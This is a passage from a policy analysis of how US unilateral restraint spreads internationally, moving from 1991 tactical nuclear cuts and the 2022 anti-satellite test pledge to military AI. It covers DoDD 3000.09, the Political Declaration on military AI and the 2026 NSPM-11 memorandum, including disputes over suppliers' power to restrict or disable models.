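The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 were a much faster exchange, and they affected the behaviour of both superpowers. A failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev that August made American officials fear that Moscow might lose control of its thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, many of them outside Russia. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate.

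On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced in a televised address that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and the warheads of short-range missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines and take its strategic bombers off alert. Bush asked the Soviet Union to take comparable steps but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar commitments and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet promises for Russia in January 1992. Together the two sides took thousands of warheads out of service, probably more than any arms control treaty had removed by then.

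Conditions in 1991 were unusually good for reciprocal restraint. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, had dissolved in July, so NATO had little use for nuclear shells that would have landed in Poland or Czechoslovakia. Bush and Gorbachev both wanted Soviet warheads kept somewhere safe. They had also just signed a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev had good reason to believe that Bush meant what he said. In the illustration's terms, racing alone was worth little and *p* was already high.

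The initiatives never became a treaty. They included no inspections and no agreed count of each side's weapons, and a stored warhead is easy to hide. American officials later complained that Russia had not shown it had kept all its promises, and Russia still has a much larger stock of tactical weapons than the United States. The initiatives also did not become a general rule for nuclear powers, although Britain gave up its tactical naval weapons in 1992.

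The American restraint has nevertheless outlasted several changes of president without any law to protect it, though it has weakened recently. The first Trump administration proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines in 2018, and Russia announced in 2023 that it had moved tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus.

### Anti-satellite tests, 2022

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,800 pieces of trackable debris. A similar Chinese test in 2007 had produced over 3,500, and more than 2,500 of them were still in orbit eighteen years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Such debris can hit any country's satellites, and the Pentagon depends heavily on satellites, so it strongly supported an American promise to stop these tests.

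On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of "direct-ascent" anti-satellite missiles, meaning missiles launched from Earth (White House, *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space*, 2022). The United States wanted to establish this as a new international norm and called on other nations to make similar commitments. Biden's officials took the same approach with NSM-25 two years later, but the anti-satellite rule was simpler.

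The pledge was also narrow. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the United States could still test such a missile against a simulated target, since this would destroy nothing. The Secure World Foundation adds that it does not stop a country from developing these weapons or using them in war.

Canada followed in May. By December, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France had made the same pledge, according to a resolution introduced in the U.S. Senate. Apart from neutral Switzerland, all were American allies or close security partners. On 7 December the UN General Assembly adopted *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), a resolution supporting the pledge, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. The resolution called on all states to make the commitment, which it described as an "urgent, initial measure".

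Far fewer states took the pledge than voted for it. *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi, 2023) counted 37 in October 2023. The United States reported 38 to the UN's committee on the peaceful uses of outer space in 2024, and the European Union's *Conference on Disarmament* (2026) statement gave the same figure in August 2026. The EU's 27 members make up most of the list. The total is about a fifth of the UN's membership, well short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink regarded as a likely tipping point.

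Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite in this way, and of these critical states, only the United States has made the pledge. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained.

Sooi interviewed officials from several governments, including those of Russia and China, to find out why. Some developing countries supported the idea but lacked the technical and legal expertise to judge what a commitment would involve. Opponents said that the resolution was too narrow and that states should start with a legally binding treaty. Sooi also found that some governments cared more about who proposed the resolution than what was in it.

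The objection about narrowness has some force. *Golden Dome*, an October 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, explains that Russia and China want a treaty against weapons in orbit, which would restrict American plans for missile defence in space. The United States prefers voluntary rules of behaviour, starting with a pledge that restricts the kind of test Russia and China have run. The United States last destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008. The article concludes that each side offers to accept limits only where it gives up little that it values.

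A further difficulty is that missile defence interceptors use much the same technology as anti-satellite missiles. Governments may therefore see any limit on one as a limit on the other, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026). The paper argues that states could separate the two, because a test that scatters debris adds little military value. No country appears to have carried out another such test since 2021, but it is hard to credit the pledge for this because the tests were already rare.

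President Trump has not withdrawn the pledge, but his officials no longer promote it. In October 2025 the United States (2025) told the First Committee that it wanted non-binding measures that did not constrain its "freedom to operate in outer space", and did not mention the pledge. According to the Lowy Institute, American diplomats left it out again in July 2026, when they listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) describes Trump's executive order on space of December 2025 as a major turn away from earlier presidents' use of space for diplomacy and cooperation.

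Congress could make the pledge permanent but has not tried. It did something similar in 1985, according to the Lowy Institute's article, when it barred tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from them. President Reagan disliked the ban enough to threaten a veto the following year.

Meanwhile, the competition has moved to weapons the pledge does not cover. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it had weapons in orbit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). In late October China fired a projectile from a satellite to try to intercept a missile launched from Earth, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026). The US Air Force Secretary responded that the United States was developing space-based interceptors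 of its own and had to stay ahead.

### How military AI compares

The table rates each case on four points that affect whether a leading country's restraint spreads. The ratings are rough, particularly for AI, because it has very different uses.

| | Cost to the leader | Ease of checking | Military value | Domestic durability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons, 1969** | Low | Poor | Low to the US, higher to the Soviet Union | High, and backed by a treaty from 1975 | A treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
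| **Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991** | Moderate | Poor for stored warheads | Falling | High, though without a law | Quick reciprocation, but no treaty |
| **Anti-satellite tests, 2022** | Low | Good, because others can track the debris | Low | Moderate: kept but no longer promoted | 38 pledges, none from a rival |
| **Military AI** | Low for nuclear launch decisions, high for targeting | Poor | High for many uses | Low: NSM-25 lasted 19 months | Undecided |

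Whether rivals joined probably depended more on relations between the governments than on how easy the promises were to check. No rival accepted the anti-satellite pledge, which was the easiest of the three to check, but the Soviet Union made promises in the other two cases, where it could more easily break them. Gorbachev was looking for agreements in 1991, whereas Harris announced the anti-satellite pledge less than two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Three cases are too few to separate these influences confidently, but the United States did not give up anything it considered essential in any of them.

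By this standard, the most promising part of NSM-25 was its requirement that humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States gave up little by adopting it, and no rival would obviously gain from letting a computer start a nuclear war. This looks like the first version of the game, in which reassurance can work. But outsiders would still struggle to check whether a country was following a rule about the inner workings of its command system.

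Target selection is closer to the second version. If a general believes that a drone that attacks without waiting for approval will defeat one that waits, then racing while others hold back looks better than mutual restraint, and an American example will not change that general's mind. The belief may be wrong, because autonomous weapons can fail or hit the wrong target, and evidence of this would make racing less attractive. But to provide that evidence, a government would have to do more than publish limits on its own weapons. It would have to share test results or accident reports, which armed forces usually keep secret.

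AI also differs from the weapons in the earlier cases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, and that experts disagree about the risks. Each of these differences makes it harder for restraint to spread. A government can destroy its anthrax and stop making more, but it cannot give up a general-purpose technology like image recognition. A shattered satellite can be seen with a telescope, but a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't only in a software setting. Proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements have to account for differences that are this hard to detect.

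Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because people can learn from failures too. In one of the works reviewed, Boudreaux and colleagues examine the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and they warn that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. NSM-25 was open to this objection. Its first objective was American leadership in AI, and its limits on American agencies accompanied plans to keep the most advanced technology away from competitors. Nixon and Bush had asked the Soviet Union to match a sacrifice the United States was making, which was easier to accept than a request to respect an American lead.

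The other weakness was that the next president might drop the policy. Nixon remained president long enough to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, and Bush received Gorbachev's answer within days, but Biden issued NSM-25 only three months before he left office. A rival deciding whether to match American restraint has to estimate both whether the president is sincere and whether the next one will keep the policy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese officials had been 90 per cent sure of Biden's intentions but had given the policy a 60 per cent chance of surviving the election. Their estimate of *p* would have been 0.54, too low to make restraint worthwhile even in the favourable version of the game. A law like the conditional test ban of 1985 could have raised that estimate, because a new president would have needed Congress to repeal the limits.

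## What happened when the United States turned its weapons policy into an international declaration?

In February 2023, twenty months before NSM-25, the State Department published the Political Declaration, a list of non-binding measures for military AI drawn largely from Pentagon policy, and invited other governments to endorse it. The declaration is the most direct test within AI of whether a national policy can become an international rule. Fifty-eight states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The United States stopped working on it after President Trump returned to office.

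### The autonomy directive

The Pentagon issued the autonomy directive in November 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (U.S. Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, 2023).

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who selects each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. News reports have often described it in those ways. "Judgment" refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. In a 2018 white paper, the United States called "appropriate" a "flexible term" because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. For example, a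 commander might send a drone to search a stretch of desert for two hours and attack any enemy radar it detects. Nobody approves the individual radars, but the commander has chosen the area, the period and the type of target, which can be enough under the directive.

The directive controls such weapons mainly through procedure. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks, and as autonomous if it hunts for any tank of a certain model. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. They must verify that the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions.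 They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. By the second review, the developers must have tested it in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review. Neither do autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles while an operator supervises, such as a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles, or systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it. The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on equipment, so an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets has to go through the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but a separate legal review is still required. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons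 or mines.

The 2023 revision was modest. Emmons (2023), in *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*, noted that it created a working group to support the reviews but left the approval criteria unchanged. The revision also added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* presented the revision as evidence of a commitment to being a "transparent global leader". But senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. Congress now requires annual reports on such weapons until 2029 and notice of any waiver. The Trump administration ordered another revision of the directive in 2026.

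For most of the directive's first decade, Washington did little to promote it as an example to other countries. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, calls this a missed opportunity and argues that the United States might have made more progress if it had encouraged other countries to adopt similar policies. The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, spread further. They state that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO adopted a substantially similar set in 2021, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey in the *American Journal of International Law*.

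### From twelve measures to ten

The State Department published the first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023, three weeks after the revised directive, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, invited "all states to join us in implementing international norms" (Reuters, *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military*, 2023). *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, lists all twelve measures in this version. A revised version with ten measures followed in November. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) provides the revised text with a commentary. Only Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration; Chris Jenks is an army legal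 adviser.

| Subject | Autonomy directive, 2023 | Declaration, February 2023 | Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human judgment** | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| **Senior officials** | Approve non-exempt autonomous weapons twice | Oversee all high-consequence uses | Oversee high-consequence uses "effectively and appropriately" |
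| **Law** | Legal review required | "Effective steps", such as legal reviews | "Appropriate steps", such as legal reviews; states also consider using AI to protect civilians |
| **Principles** | Follow the Pentagon's AI principles | Adopt, publish and implement principles | Ensure armed forces adopt and implement "these principles" |
| **Bias** | "Deliberate steps" to minimise it | "Deliberate steps" | "Proactive steps" |
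| **Documentation** | Transparent, auditable and explainable to relevant staff | Auditable | Transparent to and auditable by a state's own defence staff |
| **Training** | Operators understand the system's limits | Users and those who approve use understand its limits | The same, plus automation bias |
| **Defined uses** | Explicit and well defined | Explicit and well defined | Explicit and well defined |
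| **Testing** | Realistic tests, repeated after changes | Rigorous tests throughout the life cycle | Much the same |
| **Switching off** | Systems can be disengaged or deactivated | Systems can be disengaged or deactivated | One example of a possible safeguard |
| **Nuclear weapons** | Not covered | Human control of all critical steps | Not covered |
| **Further talks** | Not covered | Continue, including on exports | Moved to the closing commitments, without exports |

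The declaration has a wider scope than the directive but is much less precise. It covers all military AI, which Steene and Jenks take to include software for payroll and promotions. But it leaves out most of the directive's more demanding rules for weapons, including approval at two stages and the requirement that a weapon stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. Most of what the declaration took from US policy came from the Pentagon's AI principles, each of which has a counterpart in the November text.

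Negotiations with other governments then changed the text again. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, considers most of the changes improvements or very minor. Developers' methods and data now had to be transparent to defence staff as well as auditable, and the measure on training mentioned automation bias for the first time. The negotiators also moved the promise of continued discussions to the end, though Depp mistakenly thought they had removed it.

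Depp's assessment is too generous on two points. In February, states were to design AI systems so that operators could disengage or deactivate them. In November, they were to implement "appropriate safeguards", which might include deactivation. The directive's best-known phrase, about appropriate levels of human judgment, also disappeared. The nearest replacement is that states should train people to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" about using AI. Steene and Jenks do not explain this change. Many governments prefer the term human "control" of weapons, which may have made the American phrase hard to agree on.

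The largest loss from the February version was its rule on human control of nuclear decisions, which was much the same as the one NSM-25's Framework later imposed on American agencies. The United States had already adopted this policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and had made a joint statement in the same terms with Britain and France. According to Depp, many of the governments negotiating the revised text had no nuclear weapons and feared that agreeing to constrain them would legitimise them.

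The illustration of reciprocal restraint does not account for their objection, because these potential followers opposed the rule for reasons unrelated to their own military advantage. The rule was also in the wrong forum, since most states have no nuclear decisions to control. Depp suggested taking it to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council instead. Not every state objected to the rule, however. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that 63 states endorsed a document with very similar wording at the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, though China did not sign.

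### Who endorsed it

No other state publicly endorsed the February version. In April 2023, CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* called it a "unilateral statement" that Washington should work on with its closest allies. By the end of October, the State Department had still not announced any endorsers.

The revised version gained endorsers quickly. On 1 November, Vice President Harris announced in London that 31 countries had endorsed it, by Kahn's count (Steene and Jenks give 32). On 13 November, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) announced that the United States and 45 other states were starting to implement it. Growth then slowed, with 49 endorsers in January 2024 and 58 by 27 November, the latest official count the Congressional Research Service gives.

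The endorsers came from all five of the UN's regional groups. Besides close American allies such as Britain, Japan and Australia, they included Singapore, Malawi, Libya and the Dominican Republic. More than half were European. The total equals about 30 per cent of the UN's membership, close to Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of about a third. It is also well above the 38 states that took the anti-satellite pledge.

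But few of the critical states joined. In March 2024 Depp noted that India, Pakistan and Israel had not endorsed the declaration, and China and Russia never did. Britain and France were therefore the only nuclear-armed states besides the United States that had endorsed it by then. Norway, a NATO member, had not yet endorsed it either.

Although China did not endorse the American declaration, it joined more than fifty other governments in endorsing a "call to action" on military AI from the Netherlands and South Korea. It did so at the same summit in The Hague where Jenkins presented the American text. Beijing may have objected to the declaration's sponsor, as some governments did with the anti-satellite resolution. But the call to action was also easier to accept. Kahn observes that it mostly urged states to recognise the importance of the subject and introduced no substantial new measures.

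### The plenary and the working groups

The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. According to the university's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, 161 representatives of 60 countries took part in person or online. GovConExec, a trade publication for government contractors, reported that the countries were 46 of the 53 endorsers at the time and 14 observers that had not endorsed the declaration.

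The delegates chose the United States, Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal to lead a year of work on safeguards, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the three working groups. The "assurance" group covered testing, protection against errors and the ability of humans to override a system. The "accountability" group covered training and documentation that staff could audit. The "oversight" group covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and bias. The groups were to share technical knowledge and good practices and develop technical standards. This technical work was the part of the process most likely to change what armed forces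 did, because a ministry needs more guidance than the words "appropriate and rigorous" to test a targeting system.

There is little public evidence that endorsers changed their policies. They had promised to "release appropriate information" about how they carried out the measures, but no government appears to have publicly attributed a change in its weapons or AI policy to the declaration. NATO members had already agreed on similar principles in 2021 and may have had little to change. A new policy in a country outside NATO, such as Malawi or Libya, would be better evidence of the declaration's influence, but none is publicly known. The working groups do not appear to have published any technical standards.

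The declaration was derived from Pentagon policy, and its clearest effect on national policy was in the United States, where the NSM-25 Framework used it to bind the Pentagon again.

### The suspension

The working groups' year was due to end in March 2025, and the endorsers had planned to meet again that year. President Trump took office in January. In February 2026, Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reported that the process "stopped" with the change of administration. In mid-2026, Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* said the United States had "suspended its efforts". The US government does not seem to have announced the decision, so the most precise date available is 2025.

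In October 2025 the United States told the First Committee that trying to settle AI's future through the UN would be a "gross violation of national sovereignty", but that it welcomed engagement with other nations outside the organisation. The declaration was that kind of engagement, so opposition to the UN does not explain the suspension. In the same statement, American diplomats boasted that their armed forces had been the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons. The administration was still proud of the directive but had stopped trying to spread its principles. The February article in Just Security attributes this to a broader lack of interest in building international norms.

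The declaration's text and endorsements remain in place, and the United States does not appear to have withdrawn its own endorsement. The Congressional Research Service still listed the declaration in March 2026. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI also includes the declaration among current initiatives.

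The declaration gives the United States no special role, so Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal could have convened the next meeting without it, but none of them appears to have done so. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn propose that the REAIM summits take over some of the declaration's work on helping countries develop the necessary skills. They wrote this in February 2026, after only 35 countries had endorsed the final document of a REAIM summit.

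### Was it a success?

The declaration's supporters can point to its speed. It went from no public endorsers to more than forty in about two weeks, whereas the CCW had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Kahn also values its breadth. Most talks had focused on lethal autonomous weapons, which are only a fraction of military AI, and many civilian agreements excluded armed forces. She calls the declaration the most comprehensive confidence-building measure states had agreed on for military AI.

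Kahn compares the declaration with Cold War measures such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea. She argues that these worked because each dealt with a different part of the same problem and reinforced the others. The hotline and the 1972 agreement connected the two rivals whose mistakes could have started a war, whereas the declaration mostly connected the United States with friendly countries. It could make an accident involving a British or Japanese system less likely, but it gave Washington no new information about Chinese systems.

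Depp, who supported the declaration, made a similar criticism. Talking only to governments that already agree "does little to change behavior", he wrote, because the result only records an existing norm. He wanted American diplomats to concentrate on undecided countries in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. He also wanted more partners because a country that distrusts autonomous systems may refuse to let its forces operate alongside American ones or to host American systems on its territory.

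The wording is also weak. Six of the ten measures depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and none prohibits a weapon or a use. Steene and Jenks defend this flexibility by arguing that safeguards should be stricter where failure would do more harm. That is reasonable for a text that covers both payroll software and missiles, but it lets each government decide what is strict enough. They also state that the transparency measure does not require a country to let anyone outside its own defence establishment audit its systems. An endorsing country could therefore ignore the measure without other countries finding out.

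Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons had a more fundamental objection. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, called the February version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine efforts towards a treaty. The United States did oppose a binding agreement, preferring guidance based on existing law, and a voluntary declaration gave it an alternative to offer.

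Governments that endorsed the declaration could still seek a treaty, however. In the final text, endorsers promised to support other efforts and not to prejudice discussions elsewhere. Austria, which has called for a binding instrument since at least 2018, helped lead the working groups while also sponsoring the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. The declaration may have made it easier for governments that already opposed a treaty to defend their refusal, but there is no clear evidence that it turned any government against one.

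## What did the 2026 memorandum change, and can it still shape international rules?

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, dropped one of NSM-25's three objectives, which was to build international norms for AI. The public text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), mentions allies only once and does not contain the words "norm", "treaty" or "international". Trump's stated goal is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The memorandum could still influence other countries, because it changes what American agencies demand from AI companies, and many allies buy from the same companies.

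### The four pillars

Trump organised the policy into four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and get the most advanced commercial models to their staff without delay. Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customising it or building systems in-house only where a commercial product does not suit the security needs or the mission. Under assurance, systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test them. Under accountability, commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible for how their people use AI. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".

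The memorandum defines the four qualities in the assurance pillar. Software that spots trucks in drone video is reliable if it keeps working in the conditions its designers planned for, and robust if it also copes with unplanned conditions, such as unexpected fog or camouflage. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives", for instance by training a model to report military trucks and ignore ambulances. A system is controllable if people can watch what it does and its effects, and step in to correct it.

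These definitions describe good engineering but don't limit what a system can be used for. A drone that hunts people without anyone's approval could have all four qualities if it did what its commander intended. The definition of controllability also doesn't specify who monitors the system or how quickly it must be corrected, which matters for a weapon that attacks within seconds.

The assurance pillar also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Companies that sell commercial models often keep such powers. They run the model on servers they control, replace it with newer versions and cut off customers who break their terms of use. Under this rule, a company whose model helps plan air strikes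 could not keep the ability to switch it off if it objected to a particular war. The rule could also delay repairs, since a company that found a dangerous fault would need approval before changing a model in service.

As far as the law allows, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. They can make exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, but must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the pillars into contract terms.

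### What disappeared with NSM-25

NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That phrase appears to cover the Framework, which would mean its bans on nine uses and its minimum practices for high-impact uses lapsed too. The Framework also required American agencies to follow the Political Declaration, and if it was rescinded, no presidential order now does.

| | NSM-25 and its Framework, 2024 | NSPM-11, 2026 |
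|---|---|---|
| **Aim abroad** | New global norms | An advantage over all adversaries |
| **State Department's task** | A strategy to advance norms, due in 120 days | A strategy with allies on foreign AI threats, with no deadline |
| **Rivals** | Guidance on engaging them | Intelligence on their AI |
| **Law named** | Includes humanitarian and human rights law | The US Constitution, privacy law and "applicable laws" |
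| **Prohibited uses** | Nine | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| **Nuclear decisions** | A human stays in the loop | Not covered in the public text |
| **Suppliers** | No general ban on their power to disable systems | Must not be able to disable systems |

Rivals had less reason to resist the nuclear rule than any other on the list. Its removal does not mean that Trump intends to let a computer start a nuclear war. In a defence law of December 2024, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, and a memorandum cannot repeal a law. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may cover the subject. But American diplomats can no longer show other governments a public presidential order on it.

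Section 4(e) is the only remaining part of the diplomatic plan. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI technology and its uses, and on "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to American security, economic security or competitiveness. The State Department must then develop a strategy for working with allies and partners against these threats. The strategy can include sharing the findings with them.

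NSM-25 called for American diplomats to help write foreign AI rules. Section 4(e) also treats those rules as a possible threat for intelligence officers to study. It does not specify which rules. A Chinese law that made companies share their models with the army would be an obvious example. But "economic security" and "competitiveness" are broad enough to cover a European law that made American models harder to sell, so the research could cover allies as well as be shared with them.

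The administration has not given up AI diplomacy altogether. The White House fact sheet on NSPM-11 lists "leading in international AI diplomacy" as one of the three pillars of Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. But that part of the plan was mostly about tightening export controls, countering Chinese influence in international bodies and exporting American AI to allies, so any rules it spread would reach other countries along with American products.

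### What has happened since June

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to revise the autonomy directive, and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the January 2023 version remains the public policy. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence bills (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Members of Congress may therefore hear of a change before the public does.

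The yearly review is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out. CSIS wants the revision to treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, in addition to covering individual drones and missiles. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. The choice also matters abroad because a broader definition could bring targeting software under the same American rules as autonomous weapons, while many governments discuss the two separately.

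Pentagon officials have not always described the current rules correctly. In June, one told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the armed forces use autonomous capabilities. Horowitz (2025), who worked on the directive's 2023 version, had already explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it contains no such requirement. He later suggested that a revision could at least make the text easier for the public to understand. A clearer text would also help foreign governments, which can hardly adopt a US standard if US officials misstate it.

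Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hastily tested weapon might kill American or allied troops or civilians in a country that hosts American forces. That country could respond by withdrawing access to its bases or airspace. Gallego (2026) added that an enemy might trick a weapon into causing such an incident. He asked whether allies had received briefings on autonomous weapons stationed in their territory or passing through it. About a week later he told NOTUS that he had not heard back.

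Two other documents could show how much of the old approach survives. The first is a policy for AI in national security systems, also due on 3 September. Trump wanted it to match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". The budget office's 2025 guidance still requires those agencies to test and monitor high-impact uses, so the policy could restore some of the Framework's minimum practices. However, the civilian guidance has no list of prohibited uses.

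The second is a set of standard methods for testing and evaluating national security AI, due on 3 October. The Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit them to two White House offices for review before publication "where appropriate". That wording allows the government to keep some or all of the methods secret.

The Pentagon is reorganising to use more autonomous systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a proposed commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin initial operations. Creating the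 command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar command in June. A committee staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that the command would have some authority over testing and limited authority to buy equipment. An organisation whose job is to supply drones quickly might then help decide whether they are ready, which would make its test results less persuasive to allies.

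### Who sets the limits on military use?

Many observers see NSPM-11's rules on suppliers as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy that would require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical for national defence but that today's AI was not reliable enough to run them.

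On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon. The dispute was mainly about future uses and who could rule them out. Anthropic's limits also allowed a great deal of military work. NOTUS mentions reports that Claude helped to organise a thousand attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran.

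The government has a serious argument for contracts that allow any lawful use of AI. Voters can remove a president but not a company's directors, and a commander needs to know that software will not stop working mid-operation because its supplier disagrees with the mission. But these contracts leave most choices about how to use AI to the administration. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was "not making lethal decisions". However, as CNN reported, the law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions without explicitly limiting where they can use AI in the kill chain.

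Nguyen thinks NSPM-11 settles who controls a system once it is in service, but not who decides what the system may lawfully do. He lists the laboratory, the executive branch, the courts and Congress as candidates, and he thinks the authority belongs with Congress.

Google's reported contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose" but states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control. These limits closely resemble those Anthropic wanted. However, the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, according to a Fudan University summary of a Reuters report. If the report is right, the Pentagon could accept such limits in a contract as long as the supplier had no power to enforce them.

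It is difficult to tell whether other suppliers have similar terms. The Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies on 1 May, and Senator Elizabeth Warren complained two months later that it had released almost no details of the contracts (Warren (2026)). The secrecy also prevents allies from using the agreements as a model for their own.

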